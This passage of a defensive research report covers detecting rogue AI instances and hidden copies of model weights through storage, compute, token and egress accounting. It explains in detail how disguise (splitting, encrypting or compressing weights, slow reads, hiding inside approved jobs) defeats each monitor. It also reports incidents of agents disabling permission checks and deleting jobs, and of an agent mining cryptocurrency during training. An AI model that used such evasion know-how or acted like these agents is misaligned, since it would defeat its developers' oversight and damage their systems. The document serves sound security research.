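Intruders also act quickly. In a post about Google's first report in the series, Seth Rosenblatt and a colleague wrote that intruders sometimes downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. During 2025, Google's engineers saw intruders install miners and similar programs less than an hour after a customer created the machine. A billing alarm that can take 24 hours to go off would therefore limit the loss but not prevent it.

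These figures measure how quickly the intruders acted. There is much less evidence about how quickly victims noticed or how often a bill alerted them. Google Cloud estimates that discovering an incident is close to immediate with strong monitoring, but takes days to months if access and monitoring weren't set up in advance, partly because the security team has to wait for the project's owner to report a problem.

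The costs can be large because miners try to use as much computing power as they can. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons* describes a group, TRIPLESTRENGTH, that gains extra permissions and charges its computing to victims' billing accounts. Google offers some customers up to $1 million toward computing costs if its paid security service misses a mining attack. To qualify, customers must follow Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*, which start with turning on the service's specialized threat detectors. Google is apparently willing to risk money on those detectors, which is better evidence than most vendors provide, but the offer doesn't show how often they fail.

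The nonprofit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attack techniques. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019) warns that preventive controls can't easily stop the theft of computing resources, because it abuses normal system features. For cloud machines, MITRE's *Resource Hijacking Detection Strategy* (2025) also uses activity records rather than bills. It combines a CloudTrail entry for an unauthorized new machine, processor use that stays above its baseline, and flow logs that show traffic to known *mining pools*, the servers where cryptocurrency miners combine their work.

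Only the first of these would carry over well to an AI model. A miner keeps the processor busy all day, whereas a model working on a single task can leave an accelerator mostly idle. There is no list of servers that rogue models are known to contact. Heavy accelerator use is also normal at an AI developer. Google Cloud advises customers to label projects meant for high-performance computing, so that heavy use elsewhere stands out. This wouldn't help if the unauthorized instance ran inside a labeled project.

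Defenders have done much worse against quiet intrusions. According to Google Cloud, an Iran-linked group kept its access to one victim for over two years and stole nearly a terabyte of proprietary data. Spread evenly, that would be about 1.4 GB a day, or less than 3 percent of one standard deviation of the hypothetical developer's outbound traffic.

The evidence on LLMjacking is thinner and comes mostly from security vendors. Sysdig, whose researchers named it, reports that victims face inflated bills and that an underground market resells the access. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* also found that attackers are increasingly interested in LLMjacking, both for profit and as a tool in larger intrusions.

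AWS's billing alarm, Cost Anomaly Detection, has two gaps. First, it doesn't monitor products that other companies sell through AWS, including Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, so it would miss a thief running up charges for Claude. AWS tells customers to set a budget for those charges instead, but a budget alert depends on the customer having chosen a sensible limit. Second, the alarm needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a newly adopted service. *Resource Hijacking* (2024), MITRE's catalog entry on stolen cloud services, notes that attackers sometimes enable a service the victim wasn't using. The alarm would miss that activity for the first ten days, even though any spending on the service should be suspicious.

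An unapproved client inside an AI company might not generate a bill, since the company owns the model and may not charge its own teams for using it. To find the client in its request log, the company would need a separate identity for each agent and a list of approved clients.

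## Storage accounting and data-loss prevention: finding a copy at rest

A hidden copy of a model takes up disk space for as long as it exists, even if nobody runs it. The simplest way to look for it is to treat storage like a bank account and check whether the balance agrees with the transactions:

change in stored bytes = recorded writes − recorded deletions + residual

If a system grew by 12 TB in a day and recorded 300 TB of writes and 290 TB of deletions, the residual is 2 TB.

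### Why honest accounts don't balance

The residual is rarely zero, partly because "stored bytes" can mean several things. The *logical size* of a collection of files is the number of bytes you would get by reading them all. The *physical size* is the number of bytes they occupy on disks. The *billed size* is the number of bytes the provider charges for, which often includes old versions that users no longer see but leaves out the spare copies the provider keeps for safety. An operator that compares physical size with a ledger of logical writes and deletions will get residuals from ordinary housekeeping. The table covers each kind separately.

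| Housekeeping | What the system does | Residual from a 1 TB file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication | Keeps three copies of each file on different disks | +2 TB when someone writes the file |
| Deduplication | Stores identical content once and makes later copies point to it | −1 TB when someone writes a second copy |
| Snapshots | Preserve a disk as it was at one moment, including files deleted since | +1 TB when someone deletes the file |
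| Old versions | Keeps the previous version when someone replaces a file | +1 TB when someone replaces the file |
| Delayed deletion | Frees the space hours or days after the request | +1 TB at first, then −1 TB |

Deduplication is the most awkward of these, because an exact copy is the easiest kind to make and barely increases physical storage use. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared hashes of 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face and found that 1.18 million were exact duplicates. A third of the repositories contained at least one. On a system that stores duplicates as references, an unauthorized copy of a 1 TB weights file would add 1 TB to the logical size and almost nothing to the physical size.

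Newer systems can shrink modified copies as well. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stores only the differences between related models. It reduced the space that 2,890 models occupied by 70.5 percent without losing any information. A developer looking for copies should therefore measure logical size, meaning the size of the data before such reductions, rather than the physical space it takes up on disk.

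### One terabyte among the checkpoints

With training state included, each checkpoint of the hypothetical developer's 1 TB model could take up about 12 TB. If the developer saves 25 checkpoints a day, it writes 300 TB daily and must delete old ones at a similar rate, or its 50 petabytes of storage will fill within months.

Suppose that the amount deleted varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 30 TB, and that the system frees the space one day after each request. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the delay alone produces

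residual today = deletions requested today − deletions requested yesterday

If the two days are independent, the standard deviation of this difference is 30 × √2, or about 42 TB. A hidden 1 TB copy is roughly a fortieth of that. For the copy to register at four standard deviations, the developer would have to reduce the standard deviation of the unexplained variation to 250 GB, less than 0.1 percent of what it writes in a day.

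The developer could remove this error by recording deletions when the space comes free. But most copies would go undetected even if the accounts balanced perfectly. If an agent copies the weights with an ordinary storage request, the system logs the write like any other, and the accounts balance with the extra terabyte included. Balancing the accounts can reveal bytes that got onto the disks without a record, which might mean that somebody tampered with the logs. To find a copy that was logged, the developer has to compare storage with a list of the writes it *authorized*.

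### A register of approved copies

A register of approved copies lists every place where the weights are allowed to be stored. A useful entry would give the copy's location, size, hash, owner, purpose and deletion date. Software can then scan storage and look up each large object (roughly, a file in cloud storage) in the register. The residual is now the number of copies, rather than bytes, that seem to contain weights but have no entry. The expected number is zero however many checkpoints the developer writes, much as the accounts at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory were supposed to balance to the cent.

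The search is manageable because fifty petabytes can hold at most 5 million objects of 10 GB or more, fewer than the number of files that Wang and colleagues compared. The search should also check that every entry has a matching object, since a missing object could mean that someone has moved an approved copy.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), contains the best-known published recommendations on weight copies. It draws on interviews with security experts, AI company staff and government personnel, and defines five security levels. At the second level, weights may exist only on servers and may not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system." A developer must either prevent copies that break these rules or regularly search its network for them. The search must include the copies that RAND expects researchers to have made on separate servers for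 their own work.

At the third level, the weights are stored in a small number of centrally managed locations. Each deliberate copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and the developer records each one.

A developer worried about its own AI agents would need RAND's third level, which, unlike the second, is meant to stop insiders. It should probably also keep the second level's searches, which would show whether the prevention was working.

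Executives won't individually approve 25 checkpoints a day. In a practical register, they would more likely approve a training run and let the training software add each checkpoint automatically. An agent in control of an approved run could then register an extra checkpoint, but the developer can compare the entries with the run's schedule. A 26th checkpoint on a day that called for 25 is much easier to notice than 12 TB of storage growth.

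### How data-loss prevention recognizes weights

The register is only useful if the software can identify which objects contain weights. Data-loss prevention tools have to solve the same problem for customer records and secret documents. They work *at rest*, by opening files in storage, or *in transit*, by inspecting data as it passes through a gateway or leaves a machine. Inspection in transit is harder because the tool may receive only pieces of a file, possibly encrypted, and has to keep up with the traffic.

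The strictest method is an *exact hash*, which matches only identical files. Adding one byte to the end of a 1 TB file would prevent a match.

*Chunk fingerprints* fix this by dividing the file and hashing each part. With *content-defined chunking*, the data determines where each chunk ends, so inserting a byte changes the chunk around it and leaves most of the others alone. The method is slow, at 50 to 100 megabytes per second according to Wang and colleagues. At the faster speed, the hypothetical developer would need about 35 scanners running continuously to check the 300 TB it writes each day. A single 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry data 12 times as fast as one scanner can read it.

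Wang and colleagues prefer to hash each *tensor*, one of the named blocks of numbers that make up a model. An unauthorized copy would then match even if someone had rearranged the tensors or changed a few of them. Software can find the tensors quickly because common file formats for weights begin with a header that lists each one's name, shape and position.

*Labels* are marks attached to a file, such as "restricted: model weights." They are easy to check, but *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022) points out that a label protects the file's identity, not the data in it. If someone copies the contents into a new file, the new file may not carry the label. Voluntary labels are also unreliable. Lan and colleagues examined 2.75 million model repositories on Hugging Face and found that 74.2 percent had no usable information about their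 model family, and that users often copied such information from other repositories. Labels should be much more reliable if a developer's training software writes them automatically.

Finally, *content rules* match patterns, such as 16 digits that could be a credit card number. Weights contain no such pattern, but a rule could match the header of a weights file.

### How accurate these methods are

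Most accuracy tests of content rules concern text, and the results are not very encouraging. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners that look for passwords and keys in web applications against 194 known secrets. The best scanner, SecretSifter, found 77.8 percent of them with a precision of 86.3 percent. Titus had a precision of 78.4 percent but found only 20.6 percent of the secrets. SecretFinder, which matches patterns without considering the context, raised 1,402 false alarms. In *Argus* (2025), the scanner Gitleaks raised 635 false alarms on ten popular code repositories that contained few real secrets.

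A weights file is far larger and more regular than a password, so a rule for finding one should work better than a rule for finding passwords. The closest available measurement supports this. Wang and colleagues line up the numbers in two models and count the average number of bits that differ per number. With a threshold of 4 bits, they could tell whether two models belonged to the same family with 93.5 percent accuracy. Reading every pair of models in full would take too long, so Lan and colleagues compute a small fingerprint for each tensor and estimate the difference from the fingerprints.

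These researchers wanted to save disk space, and their tests did not include attempts to disguise a model. AI developers in particular face another problem, because their storage holds thousands of legitimate checkpoints similar enough that they would match any given model. Similarity can show that a file contains the company's weights, but determining whether the file should be there requires the register.

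Disguise affects each method differently:

| Check | Split into pieces | Stored in another number format | Encrypted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the whole file | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hashes of chunks | Mostly work | Fail | Fail |
| Hashes of tensors | Work for tensors that remain whole | Fail | Fail |
| Similarity of the numbers | Works for large enough pieces | Fails without a reference copy in the same format | Fails |
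| Label on the file | Often lost | Often lost | Often lost |
| Rule for the header | Works only for the piece with the header | Works if the new file has a header | Fails |
| Total size | Same | Usually smaller | About the same |
| Data read from the original | All of it | All of it | All of it |

The smallest fragment that can be matched to its source file depends on the fingerprinting method. *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash* (2017) compared three methods. One needed fragments of about 60 percent of the file to match them reliably. With fragments of 1 percent of the file, another matched just under 60 percent of them, and the third matched 99 percent. The files tested were not model weights, which look much more like random numbers than documents do, so these figures might not apply to weights.

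Encryption defeats every check that examines a file's content, though a scanner can often tell that the file is encrypted. In *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021), a neural network distinguished encrypted 512-byte fragments from compressed ones with 86 percent accuracy, and with up to 94 percent accuracy when the compressed fragments came from a general compression format such as zip. Unexplained encrypted files totaling several hundred gigabytes are worth investigating even if nobody can read them. They would stand out less at a developer that followed RAND's advice to encrypt all stored weights, unless the scanner had the keys to the approved copies and could exclude them.

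Size is harder to hide than content, but any size threshold has to be well below the full size of the model. RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their actual size, because a thief could store each number in fewer bits or take only part of the model. For the invented developer, that means 100 GB. The compression that Brown and colleagues tested could make a copy even smaller. The threshold should also apply to the total that one user or program has written, since a copy split into a thousand 1 GB files would pass a check on individual files.

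### Caches, package repositories and temporary storage

Inventories usually cover the main storage system, but weights routinely exist elsewhere. A server that runs a model often keeps a local copy of the weights, called a *cache*, so that it doesn't have to fetch them again after a restart. If 1,000 of the invented developer's servers did this, they would hold 1,000 legitimate copies, a petabyte in total, on disks that the central inventory doesn't list. Researchers also unpack models into temporary storage, which is supposed to delete files after a few days but sometimes doesn't.

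Server caches are good places for an unauthorized copy to persist because weights are normally stored there. When a server moves to a different job, its cached copy may remain until something else needs the space. Someone who deletes an unauthorized copy from central storage might miss the cached copy and any snapshot of the disk that holds it. Instead of listing each cached copy, the register can include a rule that a server may hold the weights while it has an approved job that uses them, and perhaps for a day afterwards. A program on each server would then report any large files that the rule doesn't allow.

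A *package repository* is an internal store from which machines download software. (Agents at OpenAI used one in a real incident.) It could hold weights, but it is better suited to the small forms of persistence, such as scripts. Administrators set machines to trust what they download from it, so a script hidden in a package could return each time a machine was rebuilt from scratch. To find the script, the developer would have to compare every package's hash with those of the approved versions. Exact hashes work well for this because an approved package shouldn't change at all.

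Security teams tend to exclude caches and temporary folders from scans because these folders cause so many false alarms. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exclusions accumulate in shared collections of detection rules and are rarely removed. The study's software flagged 1,642 changes as silencing alarms, and a hand-checked sample suggests that about 1,359 of them did. One rule ignores everything in Windows' "Program Files" folder. Its author added a comment telling users to replace the folder with the specific programs they trust, but three and a half years later the rule still excluded the whole folder, and everyone who downloaded it got the same blind spot. If each exclusion had an expiry date, as the copies in the register do, someone would have to reconsider it.

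### Watching who reads the weights

Splitting, compressing or encrypting a copy changes what ends up on the disk, but copying the whole model still requires reading all of the original. Reads are therefore usually a better signal than storage growth, and an earlier one. Monitoring reads could trigger an alarm while the copying is still under way, whereas a storage inventory might not list the new file until the next day.

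Total reads are no more informative than total growth. If each of the 1,000 servers reloads the model once a week, there are about 143 approved loads a day, and one more would hardly stand out. An extra load is much easier to detect when reads are counted separately for each identity, as in the earlier example of a hundred agents sharing a credential. If one of those agents had its own credential and read the full terabyte in a day, its reads that day would be 98 standard deviations above its mean.

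Access patterns can also help. A server loading the model should read the whole file at startup and then begin answering requests. An identity that reads the whole file and never serves anything is suspicious, unless it belongs to a backup program. An agent could also read the file a little at a time. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight on request, which looks harmless but could extract the entire model if run often enough. To detect this, a developer could track the share of the weights each identity has read over several months, as well as how much it reads each day.

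Some copies involve no ordinary read. Cloud storage can duplicate a file internally at a user's request, and the log then contains a copy request but no download. A snapshot duplicates a whole disk without opening the files on it. A running server already has the weights in memory, and copying them from there might leave no trace in the storage logs. The developer can treat copy and snapshot requests as reads. Copying from memory is harder to catch, and detecting it depends on controlling what software runs on the server.

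Reads are most useful as a tripwire when very few of them are legitimate. At its third level, RAND would remove direct read access even for authorized users, who would instead work through restricted software, such as a service that accepts text and returns only text. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging and for studying models' internals would break this rule because they need the full weights. Some experts it interviewed thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible. RAND also recommends honeypots, or decoys. A fake weights file that no approved job uses should never be read, so a single read would be enough to raise an alarm.

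*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, develops RAND's fifth security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. It proposes "weight enclaves", isolated parts of an already isolated network where only tested and signed code can run. Two people must authorize any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must have passed the strictest level of vetting. AI models would run experiments outside the enclaves, so any attempt by one of those models to read the weights would be anomalous by definition. The draft counts models that try to exfiltrate themselves as an insider threat, but it doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for them and relies on the overlap with defenses against governments.

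A more radical proposal would eliminate the readable file. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would both store the weights and run the model, with only a minimal external interface. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies a similar idea to whole buildings, using links that physically carry data in only one direction. Both designs are mainly for finished models. A model in training changes constantly and its progress has to be saved, so a developer that adopted either design would probably still have hundreds of terabytes of new checkpoints to account for each day.

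## Compute accounting: comparing what ran with what was authorized

A hidden copy of a model can sit on a disk for months without an accelerator, but it can't do anything until something runs it. Operators can account for accelerator time much as they account for storage, because every hour of every accelerator has to go somewhere:

available accelerator-hours = authorized jobs + idle time + failures + maintenance + residual

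The invented developer's 20,000 accelerators provide 480,000 accelerator-hours a day. Suppose that on one day approved jobs use 430,000 of those hours, idle time accounts for 30,000, failures for 12,000 and maintenance for 7,000. These add up to 479,000, which leaves a residual of 1,000. An unapproved instance on eight accelerators would use 192 accelerator-hours that day, or 0.04 percent of the total.

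The equation is useful only if the developer measures idle time directly. If the developer instead calculates it by subtracting everything else from the total, the residual is zero by definition and the unapproved instance's compute is counted as idle time.

Ordinary losses are much larger than 192 hours. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 accelerators, or nearly nine a day. More than 90 percent of the time still went to effective training, which Meta considered a good result. If the invented developer lost a tenth of its capacity to similar interruptions, that would be 48,000 hours a day, 250 times what the unapproved instance uses.

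An unauthorized instance is easier to detect in accounts kept for each cluster than in one account for the whole fleet. In the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators described earlier, unexplained use had a standard deviation of 50 hours a day, so the instance's 192 hours a day are almost four standard deviations. If the developer's fleet consists of 20 such clusters that vary independently, the standard deviation for the whole fleet is 50 × √20, or about 224 hours a day, and the same instance adds less than one standard deviation.

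### Comparing one record with another

The smallest account covers a single accelerator. At any moment the scheduler should list it as assigned to a job, free, or out of service, and operators can check this against other records. Counters on the chip show whether it is idle, and power meters provide a check on the counters. For rented machines, the cloud provider's bill shows which ones exist.

A change in one of these records usually means little. Accelerator use might rise by 10,000 hours because a team started a new experiment. A mismatch between two records for the same accelerator at the same time has far fewer innocent explanations, and somebody can check each of them.

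| One record | Another record | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduler: accelerator is free | Counters: its memory is full | A crashed job never released the memory | Something started an instance outside the scheduler |
| Scheduler: machine is out for repair | Power meter: it is working hard | A technician is testing it | Someone listed a working machine as broken |
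| Scheduler: a job is running | Counters: almost no activity | The job has stalled | The job is over and something is holding the machine |
| Counters: accelerator is idle | Power meter: heavy use | A sensor is faulty | Someone falsified the counters |
| Ledger: no such machine | Bill: a charge for it | The ledger entry is late | An agent rented the machine itself |

Memory use is probably the most useful counter, because even an instance that leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle has to keep its weights in memory. A 1 TB model split evenly across eight accelerators takes up 125 GB on each, while a free accelerator should have almost nothing in its memory. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second, including memory use, power draw and temperature. Every NVIDIA GPU of the past several generations provides these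 counters, and reading them doesn't noticeably slow the GPU's work.

The counters are much less reliable if the intruder controls the machine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with privileged access to the host can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no built-in sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari likewise say their own method depends on protections that ordinary software can't provide: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed readings, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

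An external power meter is a simpler but crude safeguard. If each accelerator draws about 1 kilowatt under load, eight of them draw 8 kilowatts of the fleet's 20 megawatts, which is too little to notice on a meter for the whole building. It would be much easier to detect on a meter for a single rack, particularly if the scheduler lists everything in that rack as idle.

The bill's total is no more sensitive, since 192 hours at $2 each cost only $384. But a bill that lists individual machines can reveal one missing from the ledger, whatever it costs.

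### Relying on people to notice

The safeguard described earlier, in which many employees might notice unwanted use of scarce accelerators, is a less formal kind of compute monitoring. In April 2026, Anthropic expected only "a moderate number" of employees to notice unwanted requests from a client with privileged API access, and only if the volume was high. It rated the safeguard a "weak mitigating factor."

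People have a reason to look for missing accelerators mostly when they want more than they can get. An instance that ran on spare capacity overnight, or on a server that everyone believed was broken, might not inconvenience anyone. But the longer it ran, the better the developer's chance of catching it. Anthropic pointed out that a deployment lasting for months would have to get past future safeguards as well as current ones, and it doubted that Mythos Preview could act coherently and covertly for that long.

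In another risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarizes the numbered claims on which the new report relies. Claim 5.3 is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from rogue internal deployments and self-exfiltration. The summary includes no separate rating for compute-use monitoring, and the overall estimate covers misalignment risk as a whole, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's view of that safeguard has changed.

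In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was not convinced by claim 5.3. He thought Anthropic would probably detect a rogue deployment that met its demanding definition, but said "the catch is obvious," presumably because a smaller deployment could do harm without meeting that definition. He added that Anthropic did not notice its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs until it went back and looked.

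The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident that shows both the strength and the weakness of relying on people to notice what agents are doing. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the agents because they noticed the missing jobs. If the sub-agents had only used some computing power, the discovery might have taken much longer. The compute balance might not have helped either, because the work began with an employee who was allowed to use the cluster.

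### Unapproved work inside an approved job

If an approved job does something unapproved, its hours still count as authorized, so the residual is zero. The experimental agent ROME, for instance, mined cryptocurrency on accelerators during its own training. To detect this, a developer has to compare what a job accomplished with the resources it used.

This is easiest for a large training run, because the amount of computation is fairly predictable. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a standard estimate that Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, also use. Therefore

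expected tokens per hour = accelerators × operations per second on each × 3,600 ÷ (6 × parameters)

where the operations per second are the speed that the job normally achieves, not the chip's advertised maximum.

If an agent diverts eight accelerators from a run that uses 512, the run should slow down by about 1.6 percent. If the run's hourly progress normally varies with a standard deviation of 3 percent, nobody would notice in the first hour. But the average of 100 independent hours has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percent, so after about four days the slowdown would be about five standard deviations. An engineer would still have to rule out a failing network link or a recent software change, either of which could easily slow the run by as much.

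Many research jobs have no expected speed. A researcher who reserves eight accelerators to try an idea may not know how long the job will take or even what the program will do. For these jobs the developer might check something simpler, such as whether a job approved for training is training anything.

### Recognizing a workload from its telemetry

Most research on this question comes from people who want to regulate AI training. Some proposed laws and treaties would require developers to report or stop training runs above a certain size. Regulators could enforce these rules only if they could tell when chips were training a model. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to detect training without looking at code, data or weights. They considered two adversaries, a customer who disguises training on rented chips and a data center owner who hides it from a regulator.

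They recorded the nine counters during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. The runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific simulations, video processing and cryptomining. They then trained a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify 30-second stretches of readings as training or not. Before they introduced any disguised workloads, the classifier was correct 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else.

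The classifier works largely because training uses more energy than inference. To learn from a token, a model first processes it, as in inference, and then works backward to calculate how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training on a set of tokens takes roughly three times as much as running the model on them. A developer can spread this computation out or mix it with other work, but can't train the model without it.

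Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and retrained it. To check whether the classifier could detect kinds of disguise it hadn't been trained on, they left one family of strategies out of its training at a time and tested it on that family.

| Round | Type of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on the other strategies |
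| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Varying how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier itself | 6–100% | 43–87% |

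Once the classifier had seen a strategy, it caught every example of it. The results for unseen strategies are more relevant to a real adversary, and they were good except in the last round, when the adversary had a copy of the previous classifier. That last scenario may be more realistic for a developer than for a regulator, because an AI agent inside a developer's systems might be able to read the monitoring code. Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to catch, because the traffic between the chips also reveals it.

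For unauthorized persistence, the classifier's main limitation is that it only distinguishes training from other work. A rogue instance runs inference, so the classifier would correctly label it "not training," along with thousands of approved instances. It would be more useful for finding inference inside a job approved for training. But if 10,000 of the invented developer's accelerators were training, the classifier would miss 1.1 percent of them, so at any moment about 110 accelerators doing approved training could appear to be doing something else. Waiting to see whether the result persisted would remove some of these false alarms, but probably not all, since an unusual training job could be misclassified continually. Real training runs also pause to evaluate the model, which is inference. And nobody has tested whether an unapproved instance could disguise itself as training, the reverse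 of what Rahman and Tajdari studied.

A tool that recognized which model was running would be a closer fit. Rahman and Tajdari describe one called WAVE, which distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It relies on a debugging program that adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute task would take at least 13 minutes. A developer could use it for spot checks but not for continuous monitoring.

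### Testing whether an accelerator is free

Monfared and colleagues make the more pessimistic assumption that both the chip and its host computer may report false information. Their method is also meant for AI governance, such as detecting when someone has quietly repurposed chips for training. They give the chip a task and time the answer instead of reading counters. If other software is competing for the same hardware, the answer should take longer.

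The tests used four kinds of task, including a search for a number that solves a cryptographic puzzle, a long chain of calculations that must be done in order, and large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as language models. These three slowed down when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But running the tests continuously increases power use and takes computing time away from legitimate work.

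The fourth test is more promising for detecting an unapproved instance. The tester fills much of the accelerator's memory with random data, which can't be compressed, then asks at unpredictable times for a calculation that depends on all of the data. The answer is late if something has moved part of the data to the host's slower memory to make room. On an H100 with 60 GB of test data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. Loading the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

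The test had almost no effect on power use or speed, but it occupied 60 GB of memory, which is impractical on an accelerator that is running a large model. A developer could use it on accelerators that are supposed to be idle, where the memory should be free. It would have to fill nearly all of the memory, since 60 GB on an 80 GB chip leaves room for a small model. Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for raising an alarm or measure the test's error rate, so its usefulness across thousands of accelerators is still uncertain.

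### Work split across accounts

An unapproved user can also divide work into pieces that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist study a case that worries regulators, where a developer splits one large training run across several cloud accounts or companies so that no piece has to be reported. They compare this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting requirement.

Their method classifies each job by its total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. It labels a job above all three thresholds "training" and a job above one or two "potentially training," and it ignores the rest. The method then adds up each customer's jobs in those two categories, combining jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total is above the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a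 leading model within a few years, someone should inspect the customer.

Seferis and Fist's central argument is that a customer can disguise a workload only by adding activity. For example, a customer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like inference, but can't reduce the computation that training requires. Seferis and Fist acknowledge one failure case, a training run whose parts hardly communicate. Researchers have already reduced this communication about 500-fold for small models, although Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to be noticeable for a leading model. They did no experiments, and their conclusions depend on assumptions that are only partly true today, such as the assumption that cloud companies will share reports about large jobs.

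The thresholds are far too high to catch an unauthorized instance. Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10²⁴ operations or more. Eight accelerators, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about four years at full speed to reach that, and an instance working on a single task would run them far below full speed. A developer could lower the thresholds for its own systems, but it would have to examine a great many ordinary jobs.

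Traffic between rogue instances would be a poor way to connect them, because they normally have little need to communicate. Two halves of a training run have to exchange updates, but two finished copies of a model can work separately, perhaps exchanging an occasional message. The developer would have to connect them through whoever started them, by adding up the accelerator-hours for each person and agent across all clusters and cloud accounts. An agent's total should include the jobs its sub-agents started, or it could avoid any limit by delegating.

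A copy of a model needs enough memory for its weights, however it disguises its activity. Splitting the copy into very small pieces would make each piece less conspicuous, but the pieces would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down and create additional network traffic.

### Counting requests and tokens

Suppose the hypothetical developer's servers generate 500 billion tokens a day. The unapproved client described earlier would add 10 to 32 million tokens a day, or less than 0.01 percent. The extra accelerator time would be just as hard to notice.

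Tokens have an advantage over accelerator-hours, though, because software can count them exactly. The developer can keep a balance for each server:

residual tokens = tokens the server generated − tokens logged to approved clients

If a client bypasses the logging system and sends requests directly to the server, its tokens appear in the server's count but not in the log. If it uses the logging system under an unapproved identity, the developer can find it by comparing the log with a list of approved clients. The comparison has to allow for canceled requests, automatic retries and the servers' own test messages, and it should leave out tokens that the software drafts to save time and then discards. Input tokens need a separate count, since an agent can send a million tokens of old conversation to get back a short answer.

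Counting can also cover more traffic than reading can. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's two internal monitors, which are AI models that read other models' work, examined 0.2 percent of tool-using API traffic from outside the most common agent software, plus 0.02 percent of all traffic. If a monitor selects each request independently with probability *p*, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* requests is

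1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a client sent 1,000 requests, the monitor would have an 86 percent chance of reading at least one of them at the higher rate, but only an 18 percent chance at the lower rate. It would then still have to recognize that something was wrong. A token count doesn't depend on the content, so it could include every request with very little computation.

The balance can't expose a client that uses an approved agent's identity, since the log records its tokens as approved use. A budget for each task would help. If an agent normally needs 2 million tokens for a kind of task and has used 20 million, someone should investigate. The clearest signal comes after the task has ended, when the agent's expected use drops to zero and even a single request is suspicious. An agent that did unapproved work during the task and stayed within its budget would pass all of these checks, so the developer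 would have to read its requests to detect that work.

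## Egress accounting: counting and capping outbound data

A developer can cap outbound data at a level that lets a model answer its customers but makes its weights slow to remove, because the weights are much larger than the text that customers pay for. Such caps do little to protect most other secrets, such as passwords and customer lists, which are small enough to pass unnoticed in ordinary traffic.

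### How long a cap delays a thief

The time needed to remove a model through a capped connection is

*T* = *S* ÷ (*f* × *B*)

where *S* is the size of the weights, *B* is the amount of data allowed out each day, and *f* is the fraction of that allowance an intruder can use. Suppose the hypothetical developer with the 1 TB model allows 1,000 GB out each day. An intruder who could use the whole allowance (*f* = 1) would need one day. With *f* = 0.005, the same theft would take 200 days.

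An intruder who used the whole allowance would have to replace every customer response with pieces of the model, and customers would complain almost immediately. Using only spare capacity would be harder to notice. A cap set at the developer's average traffic would cut off customers on busy days, so the cap has to be higher. If it were 1,200 GB, four standard deviations above the mean, an intruder could send an extra 200 GB on an average day without replacing any responses, and would have the whole model in five days. An alarm set at three standard deviations would probably go off on the first day, leaving about four days to act. Without the cap, the transfer could take just 13 minutes.

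Traffic also varies within a day. Operators often handle this with a *token bucket* (these tokens have nothing to do with language models), which permits short bursts but limits the total:

most data that can leave in *t* days = burst allowance + daily rate × *t*

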